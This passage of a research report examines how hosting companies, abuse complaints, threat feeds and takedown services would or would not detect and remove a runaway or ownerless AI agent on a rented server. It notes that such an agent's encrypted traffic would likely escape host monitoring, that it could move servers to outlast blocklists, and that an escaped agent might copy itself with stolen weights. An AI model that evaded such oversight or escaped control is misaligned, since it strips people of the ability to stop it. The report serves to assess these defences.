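Monitoring costs hosts money but mostly benefits other people. Clark and colleagues wrote that cloud providers had little incentive to watch paying customers. They wanted providers to look for attacks in outgoing traffic, but noted that customers may object to surveillance of machines they have paid for, and that software looking for unusual behaviour must first learn what is usual for each customer. Canali and colleagues declined to blame web hosts, because detecting break-ins was often not part of the contract. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), a later study of shared hosting, cites their paper as an example of the criticism hosts regularly receive, and examines what hosts can realistically achieve when customers share responsibility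 for security.

These tests understate how well hosts handle ordinary crime, because a real phishing page or flood has victims, some of whom complain. The absence of complaints is realistic for a quiet agent, however. The staged attacks were also much easier to recognise than an agent would be. Antivirus companies can already identify the Ramnit worm, whereas an agent mostly exchanges encrypted messages with a model and with ordinary websites, as much legitimate software does. The single detection in the largest test apparently came from scanning the customer's files. A shared host can do that because the files are on its own machine, but Hetzner, for example, says it has no software access to its customers' servers. A quiet agent on a virtual server would therefore very probably have escaped the monitoring that hosts used in 2013.

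### No recent repeat

Monitoring may have improved since. Cloud providers can now look for signs of scanning or mining in flow records, which summarize who exchanged traffic with whom and how much. But a short search found no repeat of any of these experiments on live hosts between 2020 and 2026. The closest academic work it found, *Launching Stealth Attacks using Cloud* (2020), describes attacks simulated in the researchers' own virtual environment, where no host could have reacted.

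The closest recent tests come from Patchstack, which sells protection for WordPress websites. In *Hosting security tested*, Rafaela, Wolcott and Jürgens (2025) tried to exploit 11 known flaws at each of five hosts, whose defences stopped seven of the 55 attacks. In a larger round, reported in *The Myth of Secure Hosting*, Wolcott, Virkus and colleagues (2026) tried 30 flaws at 18 hosts, which blocked about 26 per cent of the attempts.

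Patchstack measured whether an attack got through, not whether anyone at the host noticed it or told the customer. The company also profits from bad results. Webhosting.today's *Patchstack now underpins most major managed WordPress hosts* (2026) indicates how many hosts have become its clients. Konrad Keck, one of the two "independent observers" of the second round, is from the same trade site.

Still, the second round included ten of the flaws from the first, and some of the same hosts. Patchstack had reported the first results to those hosts and expected them to close the gaps. Wolcott and colleagues say most had not, and think many hosts assume their existing security products already cover the problem. The hosts may also have taken the reports for a sales pitch.

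## Does it matter who complains and what the complaint says?

Canali and colleagues always complained as ordinary web users, so their test couldn't show whether another sender or wording would have worked better. Researchers can test this with a notification trial, in which they collect a list of harmful or vulnerable websites and randomly assign each one to a group. They might send a detailed message about the sites in one group, a brief message about those in another, and nothing about the rest. Then they revisit every site for several weeks and record when the problem disappears.

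The sites without a message form the control group. Researchers need it because many problems disappear anyway, for instance when an owner notices the fault or the attacker moves on. Other sites are still infected when the trial ends, which rules out a simple average of clean-up times. A common solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of sites still infected after $t$ days:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \leq t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

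Here $n_i$ is the number of sites still infected just before day $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that become clean on that day. If 10 of 100 sites become clean on the first day and 9 of the remaining 90 on the second, the estimated share still infected is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The researchers then compare these curves between groups.

### Evidence and reputation

The anti-malware organisation StopBadware collected reports of malicious sites from the public. *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) used two months of these reports from autumn 2011 to compare detailed notices, minimal notices and no notice. One day after a detailed notice, 32 per cent of sites were clean, compared with 13 per cent of sites that received no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 per cent. Minimal notices worked about as well as none, probably because recipients had to find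 the malware themselves.

Industry guidance also tells hosts to consider who is complaining. In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016) tested whether this affects clean-up, using 486 websites infected by Asprox, a criminal network of hijacked machines. They wrote to each site's host and owner, giving the malicious link, the time of detection and a description of what the malware did. The messages were identical except for the sender's address and a link to a page of clean-up advice. The criminals changed their methods partway through the trial, so the researchers analysed two waves separately.

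| Sender | First wave: sites | Clean after 16 days | Second wave: sites | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Individual with a Gmail address | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| Delft University of Technology | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

In the second wave, a site that was still infected was about 2.4 times as likely to become clean on any given day if somebody had sent a notice. The differences between senders were small enough to be due to chance. StopBadware's lead in the first wave was based on 20 sites and did not recur in the second. However, with about 60 sites per sender, even the second wave could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points.

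The criminals' change of method mattered more. In the second wave, an infected page showed an error message to anyone who arrived without the exact link from a scam email, so a host checking the complaint could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. Clean-up fell in every group, which Çetin and colleagues attribute to infections that were harder to find and remove. The researchers didn't assign sites to the two waves at random, so something else may also have changed.

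*Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski et al., 2025) interviewed 24 people at hosting companies and web agencies between August 2024 and June 2025. Most of those familiar with complaints said they judged them by technical evidence, such as log extracts or a demonstration of the flaw, and cared little about style. One looked more closely when a complaint came from a random-looking Gmail address. Interviewees also said they generally dealt promptly with complaints from established security companies, so reputation may speed up the handling of a complaint even if evidence decides its outcome.

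The sender mattered much more at one host with a reputation for tolerating abuse. For *Tickets to Hide*, Dutch law enforcement gave Bijmans, Van Eeten and van Wegberg access to the company's internal systems. Whether the host told a customer about a complaint depended heavily on who had sent the complaint and what it was about. The host acted on reports of spam and child abuse material but often neglected those about copyright and port scanning. It responded to blocklisting, police enquiries and the threat that other networks would disconnect it, but could easily ignore individuals.

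This was not a randomised trial, and different senders report different kinds of abuse. Still, differences between the hosts receiving the complaints probably explain much of the disagreement with Çetin and colleagues. A host that wants to remove malware needs to know where it is, but one that would rather keep the customer considers what the complainant can do to it.

### Messages that nobody reads

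Several larger trials concerned vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit but may not have yet. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a month-long experiment involving more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. The researchers sent 35,832 reports, of which only 2,064 (5.8 per cent) reached a recipient. When a site's owner read the report, the chance of a fix was about 40 per cent. That implies roughly 800 fixes, which would explain why notified sites did only marginally better than the control group. Owners who read such reports are probably more diligent than the rest, so reaching everybody wouldn't raise the overall rate to 40 per cent.

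Delivery was less of a problem in a newer trial, which mostly contacted hosts. For *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues sent reports in December 2022 about PDF files that lure people from search results to phishing and malware pages. They divided about 17,700 domains evenly between a notified group and a control group. Many domains shared a contact, so they sent only about 1,500 messages. Emails to at least 257 contacts bounced. After a month, 30 per cent of the reported files had gone offline, compared with 6 per cent in the control group.

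Even recipients who opened a message often ignored anything outside its main text. In the PDF trial, 7 per cent of recipients removed only the few files listed in the email and left the hundreds or thousands that might be in the attachment. In the Asprox trial, about 9 per cent of hosts and 7 per cent of site owners opened the advice page. According to that paper's abstract, hosts who opened it were much more likely to clean up, but the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. The most important evidence therefore belongs in the first lines of a complaint.

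Reminders seem to add little. Vasek and Moore found that a second notice from another source made no difference. In the PDF trial, everyone in the notified group was scheduled to receive three messages, ten days apart, so the separate effect of the second and third is unknown. The number of files fell most sharply in the first days. The researchers chose the ten-day interval because, in an earlier study with reminders every 14 days, there were no further fixes after the tenth day.

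The title of *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), a study of notices to network operators, suggests that post may work better than email. But sending thousands of letters costs money, and *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contacts at scale as a challenge. Someone complaining about a single agent has an easier task, because they can fill in the host's own form or phone the host. Their report is more likely to fail because it persuades nobody than because it never arrives.

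### Hosts remove attacks and forward flaws

Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of parties about security problems in their networks to learn which features of a message matter most (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016). Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues summed up this early research in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), writing that notices helped a significant fraction of operators but the vast majority of systems remained unpatched. They tried to find out why in a follow-up trial on more than 24,000 domains. By 2025, response and repair rates for web vulnerabilities still averaged 20 to 30 per cent, according to *Behind the Curtain*.

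The interviews suggest that many hosts read these reports and decide that someone else is responsible for the flaw. Almost all the participants said they would remove phishing, malware or illegal material, and perhaps take the site offline. Companies that rent out virtual servers also responded to floods of traffic, port scans and spam. But they held customers responsible for flaws in software the customers had installed, and usually just forwarded the report. Low prices leave little time for anything more, and one participant spoke of a "bajillion" tickets a day.

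This division explains why the malware trials had better results than the vulnerability trials. The PDFs fell in between because they were part of a live attack but looked harmless, and the damage began only when someone clicked through to another site. One recipient replied to all three messages that the files posed no threat and did not meet the definition of phishing. It refused to remove them even after the researchers explained the attack. A complaint about an agent could just as easily fail because of a dispute over definitions.

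Site owners have a reason to clean up that a host may not share, because warnings in browsers and search results drive away their visitors. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) followed 760,935 incidents from July 2014 to June 2015 in which attackers had taken over websites. Google could warn visitors in the browser or in search results, and could also write to the owner. According to Help Net Security's *Solutions for the hijacked websites problem*, where Google had no email address for the owner, 54 per cent of sites with browser warnings became clean, against 43 per cent of those with search warnings. Google didn't assign these warnings at random, so the two sets of sites may have differed in other ways.

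Owners also vary in how much a given fault matters to them. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) noted that earlier trials had sometimes contradicted one another about what makes a notice succeed. Its own trial notified owners about a privacy setting that put German websites in breach of the law, chosen so that the notice would be equally relevant to every owner.

Removing the visible harm often leaves its cause in place. Within 30 days, attackers had again compromised 12 per cent of the hijacked sites that Google had seen become clean. In the PDF trial, 97 per cent of notified websites later served lure files that the researchers hadn't seen before.

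### What could prove that an agent has no owner?

A host can check a phishing complaint by opening the page and seeing the copy of a bank's login form. A complaint about an ownerless agent has to establish that an AI agent runs on a particular server and that nobody both controls it and answers for it, and the host can't confirm the lack of an owner by opening a page.

An outsider can sometimes gather good evidence that they are dealing with an AI agent. The agent may say what it is, or answer long emails within seconds at any hour. A tester could also hide an instruction in a web page where a person wouldn't see it but a language model might follow it. Linking the agent to a particular server takes more care, because its emails may go out through a separate mail service. The best evidence of that link is a log of connections the agent made from the server's IP address.

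Evidence that nobody controls the agent is much weaker:

- The agent may claim to have no owner, but language models make false statements about themselves, and its creator may have told it to say so as a sales pitch.
- Emails to the supposed creator may go unanswered because he is on holiday or doesn't want to talk.
- Anyone can look up payments from a wallet on a public blockchain. A regular payment to a person would suggest an owner, but the lack of one proves little, since an owner can leave the earnings where they are.
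- A death notice or a company's dissolution shows that one owner has gone. An heir or former colleague may have taken over.
- The creator may announce that he has released the agent and destroyed his key. This is the strongest evidence on the list, but no outsider can check that he kept no copy.

All of these are compatible with an owner who stays silent. The host knows more than the person complaining, because it has a name on the account and can question the customer. But the person named may have lost control of the agent months ago, and a false name doesn't show that the agent has no owner. A complaint can therefore give the host a reason to ask who is responsible, but it can rarely establish who that is.

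An escaped agent is an exception, because the organisation that lost it can complain, provided it knows the agent has escaped. The organisation can tell the host that it never rented the server, supply logs of the agent copying itself there, and list the passwords or model weights the agent took. The complaint is then about theft or unauthorised access, which hosts already understand.

### Two complaints about the same server

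Suppose an ownerless agent runs on a virtual server and has started guessing passwords. The company under attack might write:

> Between 02:14 and 03:40 UTC on 5 October 2026, the machine at 203.0.113.45 tried 4,112 passwords on our mail server (198.51.100.20, port 993). The attempts resumed at 06:00 and are continuing. Twenty lines from our log follow, and we attach the rest. Please stop this.

No trial has tested complaints about password guessing, but this one has the features that helped in the malware trials. It describes a live attack in detail, includes the evidence in the message, and concerns the kind of network abuse that the interviewed hosts said they handle. The host can compare the times with its own traffic records, if it keeps them. In the malware trials, between 44 and 81 per cent of sites were clean about two weeks after a full notice, though some would have become clean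 anyway. A reasonable guess is that the attack has an even chance of stopping within two weeks. The chance would be lower at a host like the one Bijmans and colleagues studied. The complaint doesn't mention an agent, because the host doesn't need to know that there is one.

Now suppose the agent has attacked nobody, and a customer of its translation business writes:

> The server at 203.0.113.45 runs an AI agent that has no owner. It sells translations and answers emails within seconds at any hour. When we asked who was responsible, it replied that its creator gave up control in March. Both our emails to the creator bounced. The agent's wallet pays for the server, and we have found no payment from it to any person. The agent has not harmed us. Please find out who answers for this server, and disconnect the server if nobody does.

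This complaint is detailed, but it doesn't show an attack or anything else that the host normally removes. The nearest equivalent in the trials is a vulnerability report, which also describes a danger that hasn't yet done damage. Hosts usually forward those reports to the customer, which in this case is the agent itself. The 20 to 30 per cent average for vulnerability reports is probably too optimistic for this complaint, because a site owner who reads a vulnerability report can confirm the flaw and has an interest in fixing it.

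The sender's reputation could matter more for the second complaint, that an agent has no owner, than it did in the Asprox trial. In that trial, anyone who doubted the Gmail sender could look for the infection. A host that can't check whether an agent has an owner can judge the complaint by little except its opinion of the sender. Nobody has yet run a trial with this kind of claim.

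## Which outside organisations drive removals?

Several organisations look for harmful servers themselves and have standing arrangements with hosts, so they mostly avoid the problems a stranger has in finding the right address, proving the harm and getting an abuse desk to read the email. They can also expose a harmful server when none of its victims complains.

Suppose an ownerless agent tries to guess passwords on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up only to attract attacks. The decoy has no real users, so every login attempt is suspicious. Its operator adds the attacking address and the time to a threat feed, a list of harmful addresses that a hosting company's software can download. The software then looks up which customer had the address at that time and opens a case.

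To receive such data, the host normally signs up with the organisation. The organisation checks that the applicant runs the network, because a list of a network's weak points would be useful to an attacker. The host then receives only the entries about its own addresses, by email or through an interface that its software can query. It decides whether to forward each entry to the customer, wait for a second report, or let its software suspend the server immediately.

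### Feeds that inform hosts

Shadowserver (2026), a non-profit founded in 2004, scans every address in IPv4, the internet's older address format, many times a day. It also runs honeypots and sinkholes. A sinkhole is a server that takes the place of a criminal one. For example, computers infected with the Conficker worm tried to contact different domain names every day to receive commands. Security researchers registered some of those names and logged every machine that connected.

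Shadowserver sends free daily reports to more than 10,000 organisations and to 201 national teams that respond to computer security incidents. At the end of 2024, the networks that subscribed directly held 49 per cent of IPv4 addresses, according to Shadowserver (2025). Tens of thousands of other network owners receive the data through their national team. Shadowserver cannot make hosts act on the reports.

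URLhaus, run by the malware-tracking project abuse.ch, collects links to pages that distribute malware. Volunteers submit the links, and URLhaus sends complaints to the hosts. It also offers each network a free feed, which abuse.ch (2019) advised network owners to fetch every 15 minutes and act on. In URLhaus's first ten months, 265 researchers submitted about 300 sites a day, and abuse.ch counted almost 100,000 removals. However, abuse.ch had no control group for comparison, and the average site still stayed up for more than a week.

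abuse.ch puts some pressure on hosts by publishing their reaction times by name. It also provides blocklists, with which other companies can keep their own users away from the malware while the host does nothing.

### Spamhaus and the cost of a listing

Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other internet crime, has more influence over hosts. Many mail servers check a sender's IP address against its lists before accepting a message. When Spamhaus lists a host's addresses, email from the host's customers bounces, and those customers complain to the host. For the worst networks, Spamhaus publishes lists called DROP ("Don't Route Or Peer") and ASN-DROP. Operators who use these refuse all traffic to and from the listed networks, including visits to websites. Spamhaus can't compel anyone to use its lists, so their effect depends on how many operators use them.

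Spamhaus found 14,952 command-and-control servers between January and June 2026, 30 per cent fewer than in the previous half-year (*Botnet Threat Update*, 2026). Stark Industries, a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that shelters criminals, ranked second among networks for newly found servers and is on both DROP lists. Spamhaus doesn't give the date of the listing, but such a host can evidently keep attracting customers despite a bad reputation.

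Criticism by name may work better on ordinary companies, although recent figures show little sign of it. In January 2026, the Spamhaus blog post *Botnet Spotlight* (Arnold, 2026) urged the abuse desks of Contabo, DigitalOcean and ColoCrossing to do much more. Over the next six months, Spamhaus found more new servers at Contabo and fewer at the other two, but neither of those declines exceeded the general fall of 30 per cent. The number of new servers mostly reflects how well a host vets its customers, so the abuse desks may still have become faster. Arnold expected criminals to move to other hosts and didn't predict a lasting decline.

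An email blocklist would hurt an agent that answers its customers by email, but the agent could still call a model over the web. A DROP listing could cut the agent off from the model if the model's supplier or a network between them enforced the list.

### Paid takedowns and the British service

Banks, shops and governments also pay companies to find harmful sites and get them removed. One of them, Netcraft, has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) since 2016. The NCSC's takedown service notifies the host or the site's owner, and government departments benefit without signing up, according to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year*. According to Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026), the company carried out 1.2 million takedowns with the NCSC over the past year and had more than half of the phishing links removed within an hour.

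Netcraft doesn't say when that hour begins, or whether a site that soon returns still counts as removed. Its *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* explains that the time until a site first goes offline can look short even if the attack continues elsewhere or soon reappears. Netcraft considers the time until the attack is unavailable everywhere a more reliable measure. An agent that can move to another server would count as removed only once it was unavailable everywhere.

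The figure also covers only phishing. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* gave a combined median of 56 hours for fake shops, phishing links, password-guessing attacks, web shells and malware infrastructure. The service may have become faster since then, but an hour would be optimistic for an agent that guesses passwords.

Netcraft credits sustained takedowns with helping to reduce Britain's share of the world's phishing links from 5 per cent in 2016 to between 1 and 2 per cent. Takedowns may have helped, but the share would also have fallen if criminals had moved to hosts in other countries.

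When a host doesn't respond, the NCSC can still try to limit access to a harmful site through a programme named Share and Defend. The takedown service passes its data to the programme, Computer Weekly reported, and participating organisations can then stop their own customers from reaching the site, although each chooses which sites to block. This protects potential victims in Britain but leaves the server running, so a blocked agent could lose its British customers and continue to work for everyone else.

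### Did a national clearing house help?

In the Netherlands, nine internet providers, the registry for .nl domain names and the national research network set up a clearing house called AbuseHUB to get more infection data to the companies that could act on it. AbuseHUB collected data from Shadowserver, Spamhaus and others, added indicators of the data's quality, and sent each member the entries about its own network.

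The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, which had helped to pay for AbuseHUB, commissioned *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016). The researchers counted how many IP addresses showed signs of infection on an average day, because over longer periods one home computer may use several addresses and be counted more than once. They divided these counts by the number of subscribers and compared Dutch internet providers with those in other countries, 60 countries in all. They also compared AbuseHUB's members with all the other networks in the Netherlands. Some of the data went back to 2011, and all of it ended in 2015.

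Dutch providers consistently ranked between 50th and 60th, where 60th was the cleanest. But they had ranked about as well in 2011, so they had little room to improve. Clean-up sped up slightly compared with other countries, but this began before AbuseHUB started operating. Van Eeten and colleagues therefore called the evidence on the effect of its launch inconclusive.

The comparison within the Netherlands was more favourable. The members' share of Dutch infections fell from about 80 per cent in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2015, which suggests they improved faster than other Dutch companies. However, the members had chosen to join, and companies willing to pay for a clearing house were probably already putting more effort into clean-up. The 2010 figure also came from an earlier study with fewer data sources. The evaluation can't separate the effect of AbuseHUB from these differences.

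It shows that members' results varied widely even though they all received data through the same clearing house. In some sources, the worst member had about ten times the infection level of the best, after adjusting for network size. Differences between their customers may explain part of the gap, but each member also set its own rules for when to contact a customer or cut off a connection.

The study mostly concerned home computers, whose owners usually want infections removed. Hosting companies' networks were among the most infected outside AbuseHUB, and van Eeten and colleagues recommended inviting these companies to join. Membership would ensure that a host received AbuseHUB's data, but not that it acted on it.

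### Trusted flaggers and rented servers

Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers and decide on them without undue delay. A national regulator can give this status to an organisation that has expertise in a type of illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and works carefully and objectively. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices at least once a year. A regulator can withdraw the status, for instance from an organisation that keeps sending inaccurate notices.

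This duty applies only to online platforms, and Article 19 exempts most small ones. The Act defines an online platform as a hosting service that also distributes its customers' material to the public, as a social network or marketplace does. Under its preamble, cloud and web hosting don't count as platforms when they merely provide the infrastructure for somebody else's website or application. A company that rents out virtual servers therefore generally has no duty under Article 22 to handle a trusted flagger's notice first. Like any host, it still has to accept notices under Article 16.

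A host can still choose to favour certain reporters. Stivala and colleagues' interviewees, for example, answered established security companies promptly. But an organisation that specialised in ownerless agents would struggle to become a trusted flagger, because having no owner is not in itself illegal.

### When the list is wrong

Errors in a feed do more harm when companies give its reports priority or act on them automatically. Shadowserver's *Network Reporting* warns that its data on flooding attacks can name the wrong server because an attacker has forged the source of the traffic. Van Eeten and colleagues suggest that some rented servers relay other people's connections, so an infected home computer can appear in the data under the server's address.

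A cautious company can wait until two independent feeds list the same machine, as some Dutch providers once did. But the feeds overlapped so little that an infected machine typically had less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in two at once. Waiting for the second feed meant ignoring more than 90 per cent of the data, and van Eeten and colleagues advised against it. A host that automatically suspends any server listed in a single feed catches far more infected machines, but each false entry takes a customer offline.

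Blocklist operators sometimes list innocent customers on purpose to put pressure on their host. In 2011 Spamhaus asked A2B, a Dutch network operator, to stop serving CyberBunker, a host that Spamhaus accused of sheltering spammers. A2B at first blocked only one address. Spamhaus then extended its listing to A2B's own addresses (all of them, according to A2B), which affected customers who had no connection with the spam. In response, A2B dropped CyberBunker, but it also reported Spamhaus to the Dutch police for extortion.

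Customers in that position have few remedies. Spamhaus deals with the network's operator over the blocklist it maintains by hand, so a customer has to persuade the host to solve the problem and request removal. Going to court is slow and uncertain. The American email marketer e360 Insight sued Spamhaus in 2006 and won $11.7 million by default after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. In 2011, a court reduced the award to $3 on appeal because e360 hadn't proved its losses.

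An agent might be able to leave a listed network more easily than a business could. It could rent a server elsewhere and copy its files, whereas a company may have hundreds of customers who rely on its current address. Listing a whole range of addresses could therefore do more lasting harm to its other users than to the agent.

### No category for AI agents

The main services would report an agent's server only if it did something that they already look for.

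| Service | What it reports | What would put an agent's server on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus, botnet data | Servers that control infected computers | Running one of these servers, for example with Sliver, a security-testing tool that criminals also use |
| abuse.ch, URLhaus | Links that distribute malware | Offering malware for download |
| Shadowserver | Exposed services, known flaws, infected machines and attacks on decoys | Attacking a decoy, or having a remote-login service that anyone can reach |
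| Netcraft, for the NCSC | Phishing, fake shops, web shells and malware control servers | Running a scam aimed at British users |

Shadowserver publishes the most detailed list of report types, with 145 in 2026. None of the descriptions mentions AI agents, although several describe one-off reports only in general terms. The special reports announced in Shadowserver's *News & Insights* between January and September 2026 concerned password-stealing malware, hacked WordPress sites and a phishing service. The other organisations may hold data that they don't publish.

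An agent's server may well be in Shadowserver's data already. Customers usually manage a virtual server through SSH, a remote-login service, and one of Shadowserver's daily reports lists every machine whose SSH service it can reach. But the report also lists a huge number of ordinary servers, so an entry gives the host no reason to investigate.

Scanners can recognise some agent software. Censys, a company that maps the internet, searched for the web page titles used by the control panel of OpenClaw, the tool behind Bewick's agents. It found 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026 (*OpenClaw in the Wild*, 2026). By default, though, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan found only installations that someone had opened to the internet. An agent with no owner doesn't need an exposed panel, so this kind of scan could miss it.

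*Silent Brothers*, a study SentinelLABS conducted with Censys, maps servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine. It describes these servers as an "unmanaged layer of AI compute infrastructure", beyond the monitoring and abuse controls of commercial model services. Such scans could give hosting companies a list of addresses, but they cannot show whether anyone is responsible for what runs there, because a neglected server and an ownerless one look the same from outside.

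Sinkholes wouldn't find ownerless agents either. They work because only infected machines and a few used by researchers have a reason to contact them. But an agent contacts a model service that millions of legitimate customers also use.

The company that runs the model service can see more, because it has the IP address behind each request and may be able to read what the agent is doing. It could therefore tell a host that one of its servers runs a runaway agent. It is unclear whether any AI developer does this. A developer that was sure enough to report an agent could also stop serving it, which would be quicker than persuading the host. An agent that runs its own copy of a model sends the developer no requests, so the developer would have nothing to report.

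## How long do reported sites and servers stay online?

After a victim, a threat feed or a takedown company alerts a host, a harmful server may stay online for minutes or for months. Researchers have timed such removals since at least 2007, mostly for phishing and malware. Their averages are hard to compare because the researchers started timing at different moments and treated the slowest cases differently.

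### How to time a removal

Suppose a criminal puts up a phishing page at 08:00, someone reports it to the host at 18:00, and the host removes it at 20:00. The page was online for 12 hours, but the host took only two hours to act on the report. Outsiders rarely know when a page went up, so many researchers start counting when it first appears on a list of harmful sites, which may be before or after anyone reports it to the host.

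The choice of average can matter even more. Suppose five sites stay online for 2, 5, 8, 20 and 465 hours. The median (middle value) is 8 hours, but the mean is 100 hours because one site accounts for 93 per cent of the total. The median is the better guide to how long a typical site stays online, while the number of sites online at once depends on the mean. If ten sites like these appear every day, about 42 are online at any moment (10 per day × 100/24 days).

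Now suppose the researchers stop watching each site after 100 hours. The longest-lasting site is still online, so they know only that it lasts more than 100 hours. Leaving it out gives a mean of about 9 hours, and counting it as 100 hours gives a mean of 27. Both are far too low. The Kaplan–Meier estimate used in the notification trials avoids this error. It comes from survival analysis, a group of statistical methods for incomplete lifetimes. It estimates that 80 per cent of sites are still online after 2 hours, 60 after 5, 40 after 8, and 20 from 20 hours until the study ends. The median is still 8 hours, the first time at which no more than half of the sites remain. Calculating the mean would require knowing when the last site disappears.

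The method can also use a site that the researchers found only three hours before the study ended. They count it among the sites under observation for those three hours, then drop it from the calculation without recording a removal.

### Phishing sites

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, checked 1,695 ordinary phishing sites twice an hour. They measured each site's lifetime from when someone reported it to PhishTank, a public list of phishing pages. The median lifetime was 19.5 hours and the mean was 61.7 hours. More than half of the sites disappeared within a day, but one lasted over 17 weeks. They left out sites that were already offline at the first check, and including those would have given shorter lifetimes.

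The lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If $\mu$ is the centre of that curve and $\sigma$ its spread, then

$$\text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

With lifetimes in hours, Moore and Clayton estimated $\mu$ at 3.011 and $\sigma$ at 1.467. The formulas give a median of 20 hours and a mean of 60, close to the measured values. Moore and Clayton attribute the pattern to the number of independent conditions a removal depends on. For instance, someone has to detect the site, and the host has to know how to deal with phishing. Most sites meet these conditions quickly, but a few take weeks.

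*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses over five months, using a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The sites stayed online for a median of 5.5 hours and a mean of 54 hours after detection. The median was a little over a quarter of the 2007 figure, while the mean had hardly changed. At face value, removals have become much faster for most sites but not for the most persistent ones.

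The comparison is rough, especially for the mean. Lee and colleagues stopped following a site after three failed visits in a row, although about 3 per cent of sites later came back. Moore and Clayton kept retrying for at least two days if a failure looked temporary. The longest lifetime for each of the ten most imitated brands in the 2025 data was between 27 and 33 days, which suggests that the software followed sites for only about a month. Lee and colleagues report a mean of 54 hours, but their separate means for sites on and off Google's Safe Browsing list combine to about 40 hours.

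Hosts did not cause all of these removals, either. Lee and colleagues examined how roughly 90,000 phishing domains went offline, and in 67 per cent of cases the domain name no longer led to any server. A registrar (a company that sells domain names) may have suspended the name, a free web host may have deleted it, or the criminal may have given it up. An agent that only sends requests to other machines needs no domain name, so a registrar couldn't stop it. Phishing lifetimes therefore probably overstate how quickly hosts would act on their own.

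In the 2025 paper, sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with less than two hours for sites that changed once. Lee and colleagues conclude that frequent changes help a site evade detection, but sites may have changed more times because they survived longer. The software checked the sites every half hour, so a site had to survive for about two days before it could show 100 changes.

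Even removing a phishing site within a day can be late. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Oest and colleagues, which found that the average campaign lasted about 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. The study covered only attacks related to PayPal. Moore and Clayton had earlier estimated that a site removed within a day of being reported collected data from about 18 victims, plus eight more for each further day, so they thought even slow removals were worthwhile. An ownerless agent that earns enough to cover its costs has no natural end after 21 hours, so removing it after a week would still prevent whatever it was going to do in later weeks.

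Companies that specialise in removals claim much shorter times. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives a median of 33 minutes for phishing, which the company attributes to direct connections and existing relationships with providers. Netcraft sells this service and is reporting on its own work. The figure suggests how quickly a well-connected organisation can get phishing removed, but it is little guide to how long a provider would take to act on an unfamiliar kind of complaint from someone it doesn't know.

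### Who asks for the removal

*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared how long different kinds of harmful content stayed online. Phishing sites were removed fastest, provided the company they imitated knew about them. Two well-known brands had such sites removed in about four hours on average.

Websites for fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, stayed online for 222 hours on average. They usually don't imitate a real company, so only volunteers tried to remove them. Websites that recruited people to launder stolen money lasted 308 hours. These sites harmed many banks, but each bank concentrated on removing phishing pages that used its own name.

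Illegal online pharmacies lasted longest, at 57 days on average, and Moore and Clayton found no sign that anyone was trying to remove them. The pharmacies used fast-flux hosting, which spreads a site across many hijacked machines and keeps switching between them. Phishing sites that used the same technique lasted four days on average. Moore and Clayton infer that how long a site stays up depends far more on how motivated the person requesting removal is than on the criminal's technique. Registrars may have found a fake bank easier to recognise than an illegal pharmacy, so motivation may not explain the whole difference.

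Strict laws didn't guarantee fast removal either. In 2007, websites with images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere, stayed up for an average of 30 days after someone reported them to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline. The true average was higher, because 54 of the 2,585 websites had still not removed the images when the data ended. When a site was abroad, the foundation told the police or a partner hotline in that country and did not contact the host. In Britain, where it did contact hosts, it expected removal within two days. These procedures may have changed since.

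The foundation had previously used a simpler measure. It took the sites that were online on one day in 2006 and found about 20 per cent of them still online six weeks later. This method overrepresents long-lived sites, because a site that lasts for months is far more likely to be online on the chosen day than one that lasts for hours. When Moore and Clayton applied it to ordinary phishing sites, six out of 25 were still online after six weeks, although most newly reported phishing sites disappeared within a day. A census of the agents running today would overrepresent long-lived agents in the same way.

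An ownerless agent that troubles nobody in particular is more like an online pharmacy or a fake escrow agent than a phishing page, since no bank would pay to have it removed. It would also be unfamiliar to hosts, which could slow its removal. When criminals began hosting phishing sites on the Italian free web host alice.it in April 2007, Moore and Clayton saw no removals until early May, after which the host removed sites much faster. In 2003, when phishing was new, people sometimes got better results by complaining about the copied logos than about the fraud. Reporting a more familiar violation may also help with the first ownerless agents.

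### Malware servers

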